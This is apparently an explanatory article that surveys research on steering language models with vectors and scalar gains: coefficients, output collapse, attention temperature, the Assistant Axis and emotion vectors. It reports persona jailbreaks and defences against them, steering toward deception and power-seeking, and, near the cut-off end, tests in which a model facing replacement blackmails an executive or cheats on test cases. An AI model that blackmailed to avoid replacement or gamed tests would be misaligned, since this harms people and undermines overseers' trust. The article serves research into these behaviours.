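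A separate proof covers real transformers at very large coefficients. As the coefficient rises, the added vector keeps growing, but the outputs of later layers don't, because those layers receive normalised inputs. Eventually the vector makes up almost the whole residual stream. After the final normalisation, the output scores depend only on the vector's direction and the output matrix, so the prompt no longer has any influence.

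Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory with twelve concepts on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as predicted. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was lowest near a coefficient of 0. It rose in both directions and then levelled off, as expected once the output no longer depends on the prompt.

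The predicted S-curve for concepts was less reliable ("more often true than false", according to the paper's appendix). The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and steering early layers gave poor results. In one test of the "evil" vector on Gemma 3 1B, the concept seemed to appear, fade and reappear as the coefficient rose. The first peak came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge model had counted as evil. A stricter instruction to the judge removed most of that peak.

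### Why behaviour rises and then falls

The judge in those tests accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a page that just repeats "ecstatic" would count as a complete success. Most users want an answer that shows the behaviour and is also readable. As the coefficient rises, more answers show the behaviour but fewer are readable, so the share that do both goes up and then down.

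A multiple-choice test can show the same pattern without anyone having to judge readability. When Bigelow and colleagues raised the coefficient beyond the range of their rule, the probability of the answer that matched the persona moved back towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a limit that would produce this figure, because "yes" matched the persona on half of the questions and "no" on the other half. A model that has lost all information about the question will therefore match the persona half the time, whichever answer it prefers.

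A very strong vector may not produce the intended behaviour. At a coefficient of 200, the most probable tokens for the lying vector included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". These words are loosely about lying, but none is a lie. To tell a lie, the model has to use the question, and an overwhelming vector removes the question's influence on the output.

### Why output collapses

When the prompt has no influence, the model draws every token from almost the same small set, which explains the repetition. Real models break down well before that limit, though, and the decline can be steep. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B at its first 16 layers. All 313 answers passed a coherence check at a coefficient of 1, but only 63 passed at a coefficient of 3 and 4 at a coefficient of 5.

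A common explanation is that a model's normal activations lie near a curved surface, or manifold, and that steering in a straight line moves them off it. For example, some models arrange the days of the week roughly in a circle. A straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside of the circle, where normal activations are rare, so later layers receive inputs unlike those in training.

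*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests this with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Moving activations along a fitted curve changed the answers smoothly from one day of the week to the next. Moving them in a straight line produced output probabilities far from any normal pattern.

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, look for curvature in how models represent concepts such as power-seeking. For pairs of activations, they divided the length of the shortest path through regions containing data by the straight-line distance, and often found a ratio well above 1. They then steered two small models along curved paths, which generally worked better than straight ones. However, a high ratio could partly reflect a lack of data rather than curvature, because their method also lengthens paths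 through regions where its own fitted models disagree.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) turns the idea into a formula in which the output becomes less valid as the activation moves away from the manifold. The paper assumes this decline, so the formula alone cannot confirm that leaving the manifold causes collapse.

The rotation formula measures how large a change is, but the kind of damage also depends on the change's direction. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares two interventions that each turned the activation by about 50 degrees and lengthened it by similar factors, 1.57 and 1.50. One produced filler sentences about strategy and the other produced placeholder text. Random directions with the same angle and a similar length gave different outputs again.

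Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the largest coefficient that does not yet cause clear breakdown, then searching below it for the one that produces the behaviour most strongly with an acceptable loss of quality. This narrows the search but still requires testing.

### The control window

Some vectors may have no useful strength, because the output collapses before the behaviour changes. Liu calls the range of strengths that change the behaviour without collapsing the output a control window, and tries to predict whether a vector has one.

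The steering in this study uses single neurons. A neuron in the feed-forward network adds a fixed direction to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, so adding more of that direction is a form of vector steering. Liu uses the cosine from the rotation formula to describe both the point where behaviour changes and the point where output collapses.

Steering with one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B switches the model from addition to multiplication. The model still added below a cosine of about 0.3, a rotation of roughly 17 degrees, and multiplied above it. Its output began to collapse at a cosine of about 0.75, and the estimated point of full collapse was 0.84, or a relative strength of 1.55. This test needed no judge because a sum has one correct answer. Steering with a neuron in Qwen3-4B switched the output from English to Chinese on all 12 prompts tested. Language switches like this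 also occurred at a cosine near 0.3.

To find out where collapse usually begins, Liu steered with 24 random neurons in each of six models. The five Qwen and Llama models collapsed at average relative strengths between 1.37 and 1.65, but Gemma-3-4B collapsed at 0.31. That is a rotation of about 17 degrees, roughly what the arithmetic switch needed to start working in Llama. Liu attributes Gemma's early collapse to its activations having almost all their length along one dimension. A vector that is short compared with the whole activation can then be large compared with its other dimensions. Across eight models, though, the link between this concentration and early collapse was not statistically significant, and Phi-3.5-mini had fairly concentrated activations but collapsed at 1.38.

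As Liu acknowledges, the claim that control requires behaviour to change before collapse is nearly true by definition. It is informative only if both points can be predicted, so Liu predicted the result for 15 new neurons before steering with them. Liu estimated the collapse point from the model's weights and one ordinary run, and the point of behavioural change from the type of behaviour. These neurons affected safety behaviour, so the test did not cover the language and arithmetic switches.

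Eleven of the 15 predictions were correct. Ten of the neurons had a control window, so predicting a window every time would have been right 10 times. A method with a true accuracy of two-thirds would get 11 or more right about 40% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence that the predictions work.

Liu puts more weight on the predicted collapse points, which were off by an average of 0.14 on the cosine scale, or about 0.07 outside the last fifth of the layers. An error of 0.14 is large compared with the range of the averages for the Qwen and Llama models, which run only from 0.81 to 0.86 when converted to cosines. Two of the wrong predictions involved neurons so close to the end of the model that no strength changed the behaviour. Liu counts these as a separate kind of closed window and not as evidence against the claim, which makes the claim harder to refute.

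### Predicting the strength a feature needs

Finding the right coefficient by trial and error for each of a sparse autoencoder's thousands of features takes a lot of computation. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) asked whether they could predict from the features' directions which ones would need larger coefficients. For each feature, they measured the smallest coefficient that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They compared this with how crowded the feature was, meaning how closely its direction matched those of its 50 nearest neighbours in the autoencoder.

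Features in crowded regions needed smaller coefficients, probably because steering one feature also strengthens others that point in similar directions. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as well aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer ones.

The strongest rank correlation, −0.546, was at layer 20 of that model. With the same measure, the correlation was about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and unclear near the end of Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen3-8B, the measure could not rank the 98 features that responded to steering. Even where the ranking worked, the measurements explained almost none of the variation in the actual coefficients (R² ≤ 0.07). An engineer could use them to decide which features to try first, but would still have to find each coefficient by experiment.

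## Can scaling existing activity replace adding a vector?

A gain multiplies activity already in the model, so it doesn't need a steering vector. It can replace an added vector when the model gives too little or too much weight to something it already computes, but it can't supply a direction the model lacks.

Applying a gain of 2 to the activation (3, 0, 4) from the earlier example gives (6, 0, 8). The middle entry stays 0 whatever the gain, but adding the steering vector raised it to 0.408. Adding the vector also rotates the activation, which multiplying the whole activation by a positive number cannot do.

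Scaling only part of the activity can change the direction of the total. If one attention head writes (3, 0, 0) and another writes (0, 0, 4), doubling the second head's output changes their sum from (3, 0, 4) to (3, 0, 8). The middle entry is still 0, although a later layer might write a nonzero value there when it receives the new sum.

Multiplying activity h by a gain g is the same as adding (g − 1)h to it. The added term is a multiple of the activity, so it differs from token to token and is zero when the activity is zero. A gain on a head that responds only to questions therefore has no effect on statements. For the same reason, a gain can't produce a behaviour on an input where nothing in the model is already producing it.

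### One gain for the whole residual stream

The simplest gain multiplies the whole residual stream by one number, c, at one layer. In a pre-norm transformer, where each part reads a normalised copy of the stream, this has the same effect as dividing every later update by c.

Let x be the stream, N(x) its normalised copy, and F the next attention or feed-forward part. Without the gain,

new stream = x + F(N(x))

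Now multiply x by a positive number c at every token. Normalisation discards length, so N(cx) = N(x), and F produces the same update as before. The new stream is

cx + F(N(x)) = c × (x + F(N(x)) ÷ c)

The bracket is the stream of a model that divided this update by c. The next part normalises the result, which removes the c in front, and the same step applies again. By the end, the stream is c times that of a model in which every later update was divided by c, and the final normalisation removes the last c. (Real models add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, so the match is very slightly inexact.)

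For example, if the stream is (3, 4) and the next update is (1, 0), the ordinary result is (4, 4). With a gain of 2 on the stream, the result is (6, 8) + (1, 0) = (7, 8). This is twice (3.5, 4), the original stream plus half the update, so it has the same direction.

A gain of 2 at an early layer halves the contribution of nearly the whole model, including its grammar, knowledge and tone, while the same gain after the last layer has no effect. A uniform gain is therefore a crude control, and most methods scale selected parts instead.

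The derivation also helps explain why making a rotated activation 20% longer reduced the damage in Aparin and Gaintseva's tests. In a pre-norm model, the extra length has the same effect as dividing all later updates at that token by 1.2. Some of the damage from the rotation must therefore have come from how later layers responded to it.

### Learned gains at chosen places

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, tested whether gains could make small models switch between two answers. They gave each chosen place in the model (a layer, a token position and a type of output) its own learned weight w, and set its gain to

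gain = 1 + βw

The single number β controls all the gains. At β = 0, every gain is 1 and the model is unmodified. The researchers used gradient descent to learn weights that would make the model favour the correct answer at β = 1 and the wrong one at β = −1. The training also penalised changes to the probabilities of other tokens and pushed most weights towards zero.

One task gave the model a false statement that contradicted its knowledge: "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:". The other asked the model to complete sentences such as "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to". In both tasks, the model already had access to the two candidate answers, from the prompt or from training. These conditions favour scaling existing activity, and success under them doesn't show that scaling could introduce a new tone or topic.

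Scaling existing activity requires learning far fewer numbers than adding vectors. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2-XL, using one scaling weight for each token at each layer takes 912 weights, while using a separate steering vector in each of those places would take 1,459,200 numbers.

Across many training settings, scaling existing activity and adding a vector offered similar trade-offs between switching the answer and leaving other tokens alone. But at one fixed setting on the capitals task, adding a vector did much better. A score of 0 in the table means the answers always switched as intended, and more negative scores mean larger average shortfalls.

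| Method | Training prompts | New prompts | New wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed gains | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Steering vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Gains computed from each activation | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

The last row is for a version that computes each w from the direction of the current activation, so the gain can follow the relevant word when it moves. This version did nearly as well as vectors, but it lacks the fixed weights that made the method a simple global control. Fixed gains and vectors were both tied to token positions, so they only worked on prompts of the same length.

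The learned gains were easier to interpret than the vectors. They strengthened activations at the correct name in the prompt and weakened them at the wrong one. When Stoehr and colleagues trained the vectors five times on the same prompt, they got different directions each time. The largest models in these tests had about 1.5 billion parameters. More recent work has tried gains on larger models and ordinary benchmarks.

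### One strength for a hundred entries

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) scales at most 100 individual entries of a model's activations. When a weight matrix multiplies an activation, each entry sets how much of one column of the matrix is added to the output. Scaling an entry by g therefore adds (g − 1) times its usual contribution. In effect, this adds the column as a steering vector, with a coefficient that depends on the entry's original value.

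The researchers chose the entries by running the model on pairs of good and bad answers and counting how often each entry's value was higher for the good answer. An entry that was higher in 90% of pairs gets a gain of 1 + 0.9β, and one that was lower in 90% gets 1 − 0.9β. A single number, β, again controls the strength for the whole set.

This rule can push a negative entry the wrong way. Suppose an entry is usually −1 for good answers and −2 for bad ones. Because it is higher for good answers, the rule gives it a gain above 1. A gain of 1.5 turns −1.5 into −2.25, which is further from the −1 typical of good answers. An added vector avoids this problem because it moves the entry in the same direction whatever its sign.

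The method still did well on average. The table shows mean accuracy on three commonsense tests and two sets of maths problems. CAA changed about 4,000 entries. The last two columns show the results of scaling in different parts of the model.

| Model | Unmodified | CAA | Scaled attention entries | Scaled feed-forward entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56.0 | 58.5 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
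| Gemma-2-9B | 78.2 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6 | 80.6 | 83.2 | 81.5 |

These results don't separate the effect of scaling from the effect of choosing which entries to scale. To test this on Gemma, Feng and colleagues replaced scaling with a fixed addition based on the average difference between good and bad answers. Accuracy fell from 83.96% with scaling to 82.05% with addition, compared with 78.21% for the unmodified model, so addition kept about two-thirds of the improvement. Scaling randomly chosen entries reached only 79.08%, so choosing the right entries mattered more than whether the method multiplied or added.

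The two approaches differ much less at very large gains. When the researchers raised the strength on a single entry towards 100,000, the output converged on a set of tokens associated with that entry's column, and added vectors have a similar limit.

### Scaling what one layer adds

A gain can also multiply the update that a layer adds to the stream. If the stream is (3, 4) and the layer adds (1, 0), a gain of 1 gives the usual (4, 4), a gain of 0 skips the layer and gives (3, 4), and a gain of −1 subtracts the update and gives (2, 4).

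*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a factor to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It measures how widely one layer spreads its attention while the model reads the prompt, then compares this with the spread while the model writes its answer. If attention stays unusually spread out, *TERM* lowers the factor for that layer's updates at recent tokens from 1 to as low as −1.

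Across seven kinds of attack, the average share of attacks that failed rose from 38.1% to 97.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 41.4% to 98.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.3% to 89.3% on Gemma-2-9B. The models also refused fewer harmless requests on sensitive topics (1.4% instead of 5.6% on Llama). The benefit was much smaller for some other models, such as Qwen3-8B, where the share of attacks that failed rose only from 66.7% to 68.4%.

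To produce these results, the method had to reverse the layer's update, not just weaken it. When Dang and colleagues stopped the factor from going below zero, the defence rate on Llama was only 41.7%. The method also had to compare attention with its level on the same prompt. Without that comparison, it stopped 93.7% of attacks but refused 77.8% of harmless requests.

The second result suggests that a fixed factor would be a poor defence, since it would act on harmless prompts too. The successful version changes its factor at every token in response to the input, so it falls outside the definition of a global scalar control. The researchers found that the intervention moved the average activation for harmful prompts towards a refusal direction, but this doesn't explain why reversing one layer's update has that effect. They left testing against attacks designed to defeat the method for future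 work.

### Attention temperature

Attention heads use a softmax to turn scores into weights, and attention temperature divides the scores before the softmax. Suppose a head gives three tokens the scores 2, 1 and 0.

| Attention temperature | Scores after division | Attention weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| 1 (neutral) | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 |

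A low temperature concentrates a head's attention on the highest-scoring token, and a very high one gives every token almost the same weight. Temperature can't give a lower-scoring token more weight than a higher-scoring one, but it can still change the head's output by changing the proportions in which the head combines information from the tokens.

The best temperature depends on the length of the text. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 5 and every other token has a score of 0. The table shows how much attention the relevant token gets.

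| Tokens in the text | Neutral temperature | Temperature 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% |

Each irrelevant token gets little attention, but together they can take most of it. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, derive how much the scores must be multiplied to counter this. For each distance below the top score, they count the tokens whose scores are within that distance of the top, then divide the logarithm of the count by the distance. The largest result is the critical multiplier. With 1,000 tokens in the example, it is ln(1,000) ÷ 5 = 1.38, which gives the relevant token about half the attention. They prove that, as texts get longer, multipliers far below the critical value fail to separate the leading tokens, while those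 far above it put almost all the attention on one token.

Published rules for long texts differ in how quickly the multiplier should grow with the number of tokens, n. Some make it proportional to the square root of log n, some to log n, and some to the square of log n. According to Hayase and Karakida, each can be right for a different pattern of scores. They tested Qwen-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, on books and mathematical texts longer than its 8,192-token training window. It predicted text best when the multiplier grew as log n raised to a power between 2 and 2.5, although its built-in rule used a power of 1. In a small GPT model that learned its own multiplier for each position, the best-fitting power was 0.4 to 0.5.

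An engineer therefore can't assume that one attention temperature will have the same effect on a short question and a long document. These experiments measured how well models predicted text and the multipliers learned in training, so they don't show which behaviours would change.

### Flatter attention and recall

A higher attention temperature can also make a model worse at recalling what it learned in training. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about 200 invented authors, whose details a model first learns through fine-tuning. The researchers raised the temperature in every attention head and measured the probability the model assigned to each token of the correct answers.

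The probability of tokens that carried facts fell much more sharply than that of grammatical words such as "is" and "the". At moderate temperatures, a model might therefore write a fluent answer with the wrong facts. At very high temperatures, each head averages the earlier tokens, and the text becomes incoherent.

This doesn't show that temperature can remove one chosen fact. Grammatical words are often easy to guess from nearby words, so flatter attention may weaken any recall that depends on finding a particular earlier word. Zare Zade and colleagues use the flattened model only as a teacher. They train a normal copy to imitate it on the facts to be forgotten, and use other training examples to preserve the rest of the copy's knowledge. Their forgetting results come from that retraining. The only evidence that attention temperature can control a running model is the change in token probabilities.

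### Scaling attention to the instructions

Attention temperature changes the scores of all tokens. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) changes only the scores of tokens in instructions, such as "do not use any commas". An attention head computes each score by comparing the current token with an earlier token's key, which is a list of numbers. Multiplying the key by 2 doubles the score.

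The multiplier worked almost like an on/off switch. As it rose, the change inside the model levelled off almost at once, and accuracy stayed stable for multipliers from 10 to 100,000. The softmax causes this. Suppose an instruction token has an attention score of 1 and two other tokens have scores of 2 and 0. The instruction gets 24% of the attention without a multiplier, 47% when its key is doubled, 95% when it is multiplied by 5 and over 99.9% when it is multiplied by 10, so larger multipliers change almost nothing. If the instruction's score had been negative, multiplying its key would have reduced the attention it received.

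Changing the number of layers gave finer control. Kang and Kim fixed the multiplier at 100 and ranked the layers by how much scaling each one changed the rest of the model. As they scaled more layers, the total internal change increased smoothly. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, scaling one or two layers improved instruction following only slightly, and scaling more made accuracy fall steeply.

The full method avoids this fall by checking every token. It first scales all the layers and finds the token the scaled model would choose. If the ordinary model gives that token less than half the probability of its own first choice, the method halves the number of scaled layers and tries again. This raised accuracy on a test of checkable instructions from 77.5% to 81.8%. Scaling random prompt tokens with the same safeguard reached 79.2%, so emphasis on the instructions probably accounts for only part of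 the improvement. Like the jailbreak defence, the method sets the strength separately for each token, and no fixed number of layers worked as well.

### Sampling temperature and whole texts

Sampling temperature scales the output scores by a gain of 1/temperature. The final normalisation would cancel a gain applied to the residual stream just before it, but temperature acts after that step, so it still has an effect.

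*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that, for a single choice of token, a higher temperature increases entropy, a measure of how uncertain the choice is. It also shows that temperature reaches a given entropy with the smallest possible change to the probabilities, by a standard measure of difference. Among methods that rescale or mix the scores linearly, temperature is the only one that never changes which option is most likely.

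Mattei and Loureiro challenge the common assumption that a higher temperature also makes whole texts more varied. A small example proves that it can make them less varied. Suppose a model starts a reply with "Once" 90% of the time and then chooses among 1,024 equally likely stories. The other 10% of the time, it starts with "Sorry" and always gives the same refusal. At a temperature of 2, it starts with "Once" only 75% of the time and gives the refusal 25% of the time.

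| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy of the first token | 0.47 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Average entropy of the rest | 9.00 bits | 7.50 bits |
| Entropy of the whole reply | 9.47 bits | 8.31 bits |

The first token becomes less predictable, but the model more often takes the path with only one continuation, so the replies as a whole become less varied. This proves only that entropy can fall. In practice, a very high temperature usually produces a wide range of nonsense. More varied replies aren't necessarily more useful. Mattei and Loureiro cite a 2024 study by Peeperkorn and colleagues, which found only a very weak correlation between temperature and creativity.

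### The comparison with neuromodulators

Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and noradrenaline, are chemicals that change how strongly brain cells respond to their inputs. They can alter the behaviour of a whole network without rewiring it, which makes them a natural comparison for a gain in a language model.

Changing one such number can have a large effect in an artificial recurrent network, which feeds its state at each step into the next step. In the simplest case, a single neuron multiplies its previous state by a at each step. If a is 0.9, about 4% of an input remains after 30 steps. Raising a by 10%, to 0.99, leaves 74%. If a is above 1, old inputs grow at every step.

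*Shaping dynamical neural computations using spatiotemporal constraints* (Kim, Larsen and Parkes, 2023) describes the same effect in a network of 50 randomly connected neurons. The task was to reproduce a brief signal from 30 steps earlier. With no connections between the neurons, the network kept no trace of the signal. At a connection strength of 1.2, it could recall the signal much better. At 1.6, the state held a mixture of more past inputs than 50 neurons could represent. The best setting was in the middle, as it often is for steering. However, the researchers trained the network's output for the task, whereas a gain in a language model is applied after training has fixed the output.

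The analogy is weaker for transformers. A recurrent network applies the same connections at every step, so a small change in their strength compounds over time. A transformer passes each token once through a series of different layers, and attention can use information from a token 1,000 positions back without carrying it through 1,000 steps. Normalisation also cancels part of the effect of a uniform gain. The closest thing a transformer has to a recurrent loop is text generation, where each token it writes becomes part of its input.

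Neuromodulation is also less uniform than scaling by a single number. A neuromodulator's effect on a cell depends on the cell's receptors, and the brain adjusts how much it releases as circumstances change. A defence that adjusts a layer's factor at every token resembles this ongoing adjustment more closely than a gain that an engineer sets once.

None of the language-model experiments described here tests the comparison directly. A direct test would vary one gain in a trained model and measure how far back in a text the model could still find and use a fact. The nearest result is Hayase and Karakida's test of Qwen-7B-Chat, where intermediate sharpening worked best on long texts. That test measured how well the model predicted the text overall, not whether it could recall a particular fact.

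## Which behaviours can a single number shift?

Steering can change a model's personality, its tone, the layout of its answers, how readily it breaks rules and how long it reasons. It is much less reliable at making a model imitate a particular person or write in a form such as rhyme. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, testing 50 behaviours on one model.

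### Fifty behaviours

Bas and Novak worked with Llama-3.1-8B and sorted the behaviours into five groups: personality traits, misaligned behaviour such as deception and power-seeking, persona archetypes such as pirates and vegan advocates, writing style, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each behaviour they wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for the opposite or neutral behaviour. They paired every prompt with 20 questions and took the difference between the two sets' average activations at layer 15.

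For comparison, the model was also prompted to act as the persona. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Group | Steering | Prompting the same model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for style were mixed. Steering could produce double spacing, but it often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters. Its largest gain over prompting was more than 60 points, for hallucination (making things up). Part of that gap may exist because safety training makes a model less likely to follow a prompt to invent facts.

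As the coefficient increased from 1 to 20, behaviour scores rose to a peak at a low or moderate coefficient, then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. That average may include settings too strong to be useful, so it probably overstates the loss of relevance at a well-chosen coefficient.

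For the vegan persona, Bas and Novak show that vectors built from more examples could take higher coefficients before the answers got worse. They conclude that about 10 examples are enough to find the direction, while 100 or more reduce the noise in it. This is consistent with how averages behave. Random differences between two small groups of examples make the vector longer without making it more accurate, and going from 10 examples to 100 shrinks these differences by a factor of about three.

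The separation between the two groups of examples did not predict how well steering worked. Across the 50 behaviours, its correlation with the steered score was −0.045, which is effectively zero. With only 50 behaviours, though, the test could have missed a modest correlation. The paper also describes the separation in one place as a distance between activations and in another as a difference in behaviour scores, so it isn't clear which of the two failed to predict the steered score.

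### Do traits steer better than facts?

Bas and Novak attribute their results to the difference between dispositions and knowledge. On their account, a vector can make a model more neurotic because neuroticism affects how it says everything, but a "Marie Curie vector" can't supply the facts of her life unless something in the prompt has already brought them up.

The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. In the same paper's experiment on coefficients, persona archetypes and style peaked highest, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower and declined sooner, which is nearly the reverse of the ranking above. The only finding common to both analyses is that public figures did worst.

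The scoring didn't measure knowledge of biographical facts either, only how well the judge thought an answer fitted the figure. Pirates also fit the theory poorly, because talking like a pirate takes a few stock words that any language model knows, yet archetypes as a group scored more than 21 points lower than with prompting.

The choice of layer and token may explain some of the failures. Bas and Novak steered only layer 15 and say that other layers might suit other behaviours. Davarmanesh and colleagues used attention to choose the token and steered many layers. They succeeded with most of the personas and experts they tried on a Llama of the same size. They used a different judge and different questions, so the scores can't be compared directly, but their result suggests that steering can shift identities too.

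Steering vectors shift some features of writing style more easily than others. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 style preferences and tuned each one's layer and coefficient on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Six preferences were among the ten easiest to steer in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Six were among the ten hardest in both: rhyme, screenplay format, tweet style, question-and-answer format, third-person narration and conditional sentences.

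None of the hard preferences requires special knowledge. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that a preference is easier when it resembles the way models already write and affects the whole text. A formal tone suits every word, so a constant push at every token works well for it. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, but a constant push is the same throughout the line. This explains more of the results than "traits, not facts" does, but the researchers found the pattern after seeing the data, and some preferences don't fit it. Emoji worked well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama.

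Steering can also change the purpose of a text. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to write one question about a topic and used steering alone to choose among seven kinds of question. At the best coefficients, more than 90% of the questions were of the intended kind when the target was consequences, implementation, evidence or alternatives, about 70% when it was criteria or causes, and about 60% when it was scope. Questions about causes and evidence began to lose fluency at lower coefficients than the others. Qwen3.6-27B both filtered the training examples and judged the results, so the scores may be higher than an independent judge would give.

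### The Assistant Axis

Chat models normally answer as a helpful assistant, a character that developers train into them after they have learned to predict text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B and found a direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to that character.

The researchers began with 275 roles, from editors and jesters to ghosts and hive minds. They wrote five system prompts for each role and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers for each role. They used a judge model to remove the answers that didn't show the role. They then averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers to get one vector for each role, or two if the model sometimes played the role fully and sometimes only in part. They also collected answers from the model as its ordinary self.

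Principal component analysis of the role vectors gave a main direction with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. It was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 in how the roles lined up. The ordinary assistant sat almost at the end of this direction but in the middle range of the others. Lu and colleagues then defined the axis more simply:

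Assistant Axis = average activation of the ordinary assistant − average of the vectors for fully played roles

Steering the models away from the assistant had two effects, depending on its strength. It first made them more willing to drop their default identity and become someone else. Without steering, Qwen still said that Alibaba had developed it when told to be an economist, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering moved Llama and Gemma into mystical, theatrical prose that nobody had asked for.

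Steering towards the assistant protected against jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character who would comply. Without steering, these prompts got harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions asked plainly. Steered models gave far fewer harmful answers, mostly replacing them with harmless ones, with only a small rise in refusals in some models.

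Part of the axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions, which had only learned to predict text. The steered base models completed sentences such as "My job is to" with more descriptions of therapists and consultants and fewer of people with a religious purpose.

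### How conversations move along the axis

The researchers tested whether models leave the assistant character without a jailbreak by having other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects and measured where each answer fell on the axis. The three models stayed in their usual range during coding and writing help, but all moved well outside it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

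The model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written, although the paper's word for its movement, "drift", suggests a gradual slide. The latest user message, represented as a list of numbers by a separate model, predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. The position appears to move steadily because the user's messages become steadily more emotional or more insistent. Requests for practical explanations brought it back.

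Position on the axis was moderately related to harm. After a first turn that took Qwen far from the assistant, it was more likely to give a harmful answer to a harmful question on the second turn (correlations across the models' tests ran from 0.39 to 0.52). The character also mattered, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

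### Limiting movement instead of adding to it

Ordinary steering pushes every activation, including those that are already where the engineer wants them. Lu and colleagues instead set a minimum, τ, for the activation's position on the axis, and called this activation capping. If v is the axis scaled to length 1 and p is the activation's position along it, the rule is

if p is below τ, add (τ − p)v; otherwise change nothing

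Capping with a minimum of 5 raises an activation of 3 to 5 and leaves an activation of 7 unchanged. The minimum is a single number that applies to every input, but the amount added varies from token to token, so capping falls just outside the strict definition of a global scalar control. The neutral setting for capping is any minimum that no activation falls below.

The researchers tried several minimums and ranges of layers in Qwen and Llama. The best minimum was the 25th percentile of the positions in their role-playing data, which was close to the ordinary assistant's average. They applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later part of each model.

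This reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some scores rose slightly. Since the jailbreaks originally worked 65% to 88% of the time, a 60% cut would still leave about a quarter to a third of attempts succeeding. The researchers also chose the settings using these same tests, so the balance of safety and capability may be somewhat worse on new ones.

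The chosen settings were checked by replaying several long conversations. In one, a user became convinced of having awakened a conscious AI and mentioned that relatives were worried. Unmodified Qwen encouraged the belief, while capped Qwen answered with caution. In others, the unmodified model encouraged a distressed user's isolation, while the capped model suggested seeking support from other people. These are single cases with simulated or role-playing users, and none of the three models was a frontier model or had its reasoning mode switched on.

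### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic has tested steering on one of its own commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 171 emotion words. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion without naming it. To make each vector, the researchers averaged the activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text. The vectors represent emotion concepts, and become active for the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as the assistant's. The researchers take no position on whether the model feels anything.

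The most striking tests used very small strengths. A relative strength of 0.05 typically turns an activation by only about 3 degrees. In one test, the model worked as an email assistant that was about to be replaced and discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. In another, it was asked for a function that sums a list faster than is possible, but it could cheat with a shortcut that worked only on the test cases. The table shows how often the model resorted to blackmail in the first test and cheating in the second.

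| Steering at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating |
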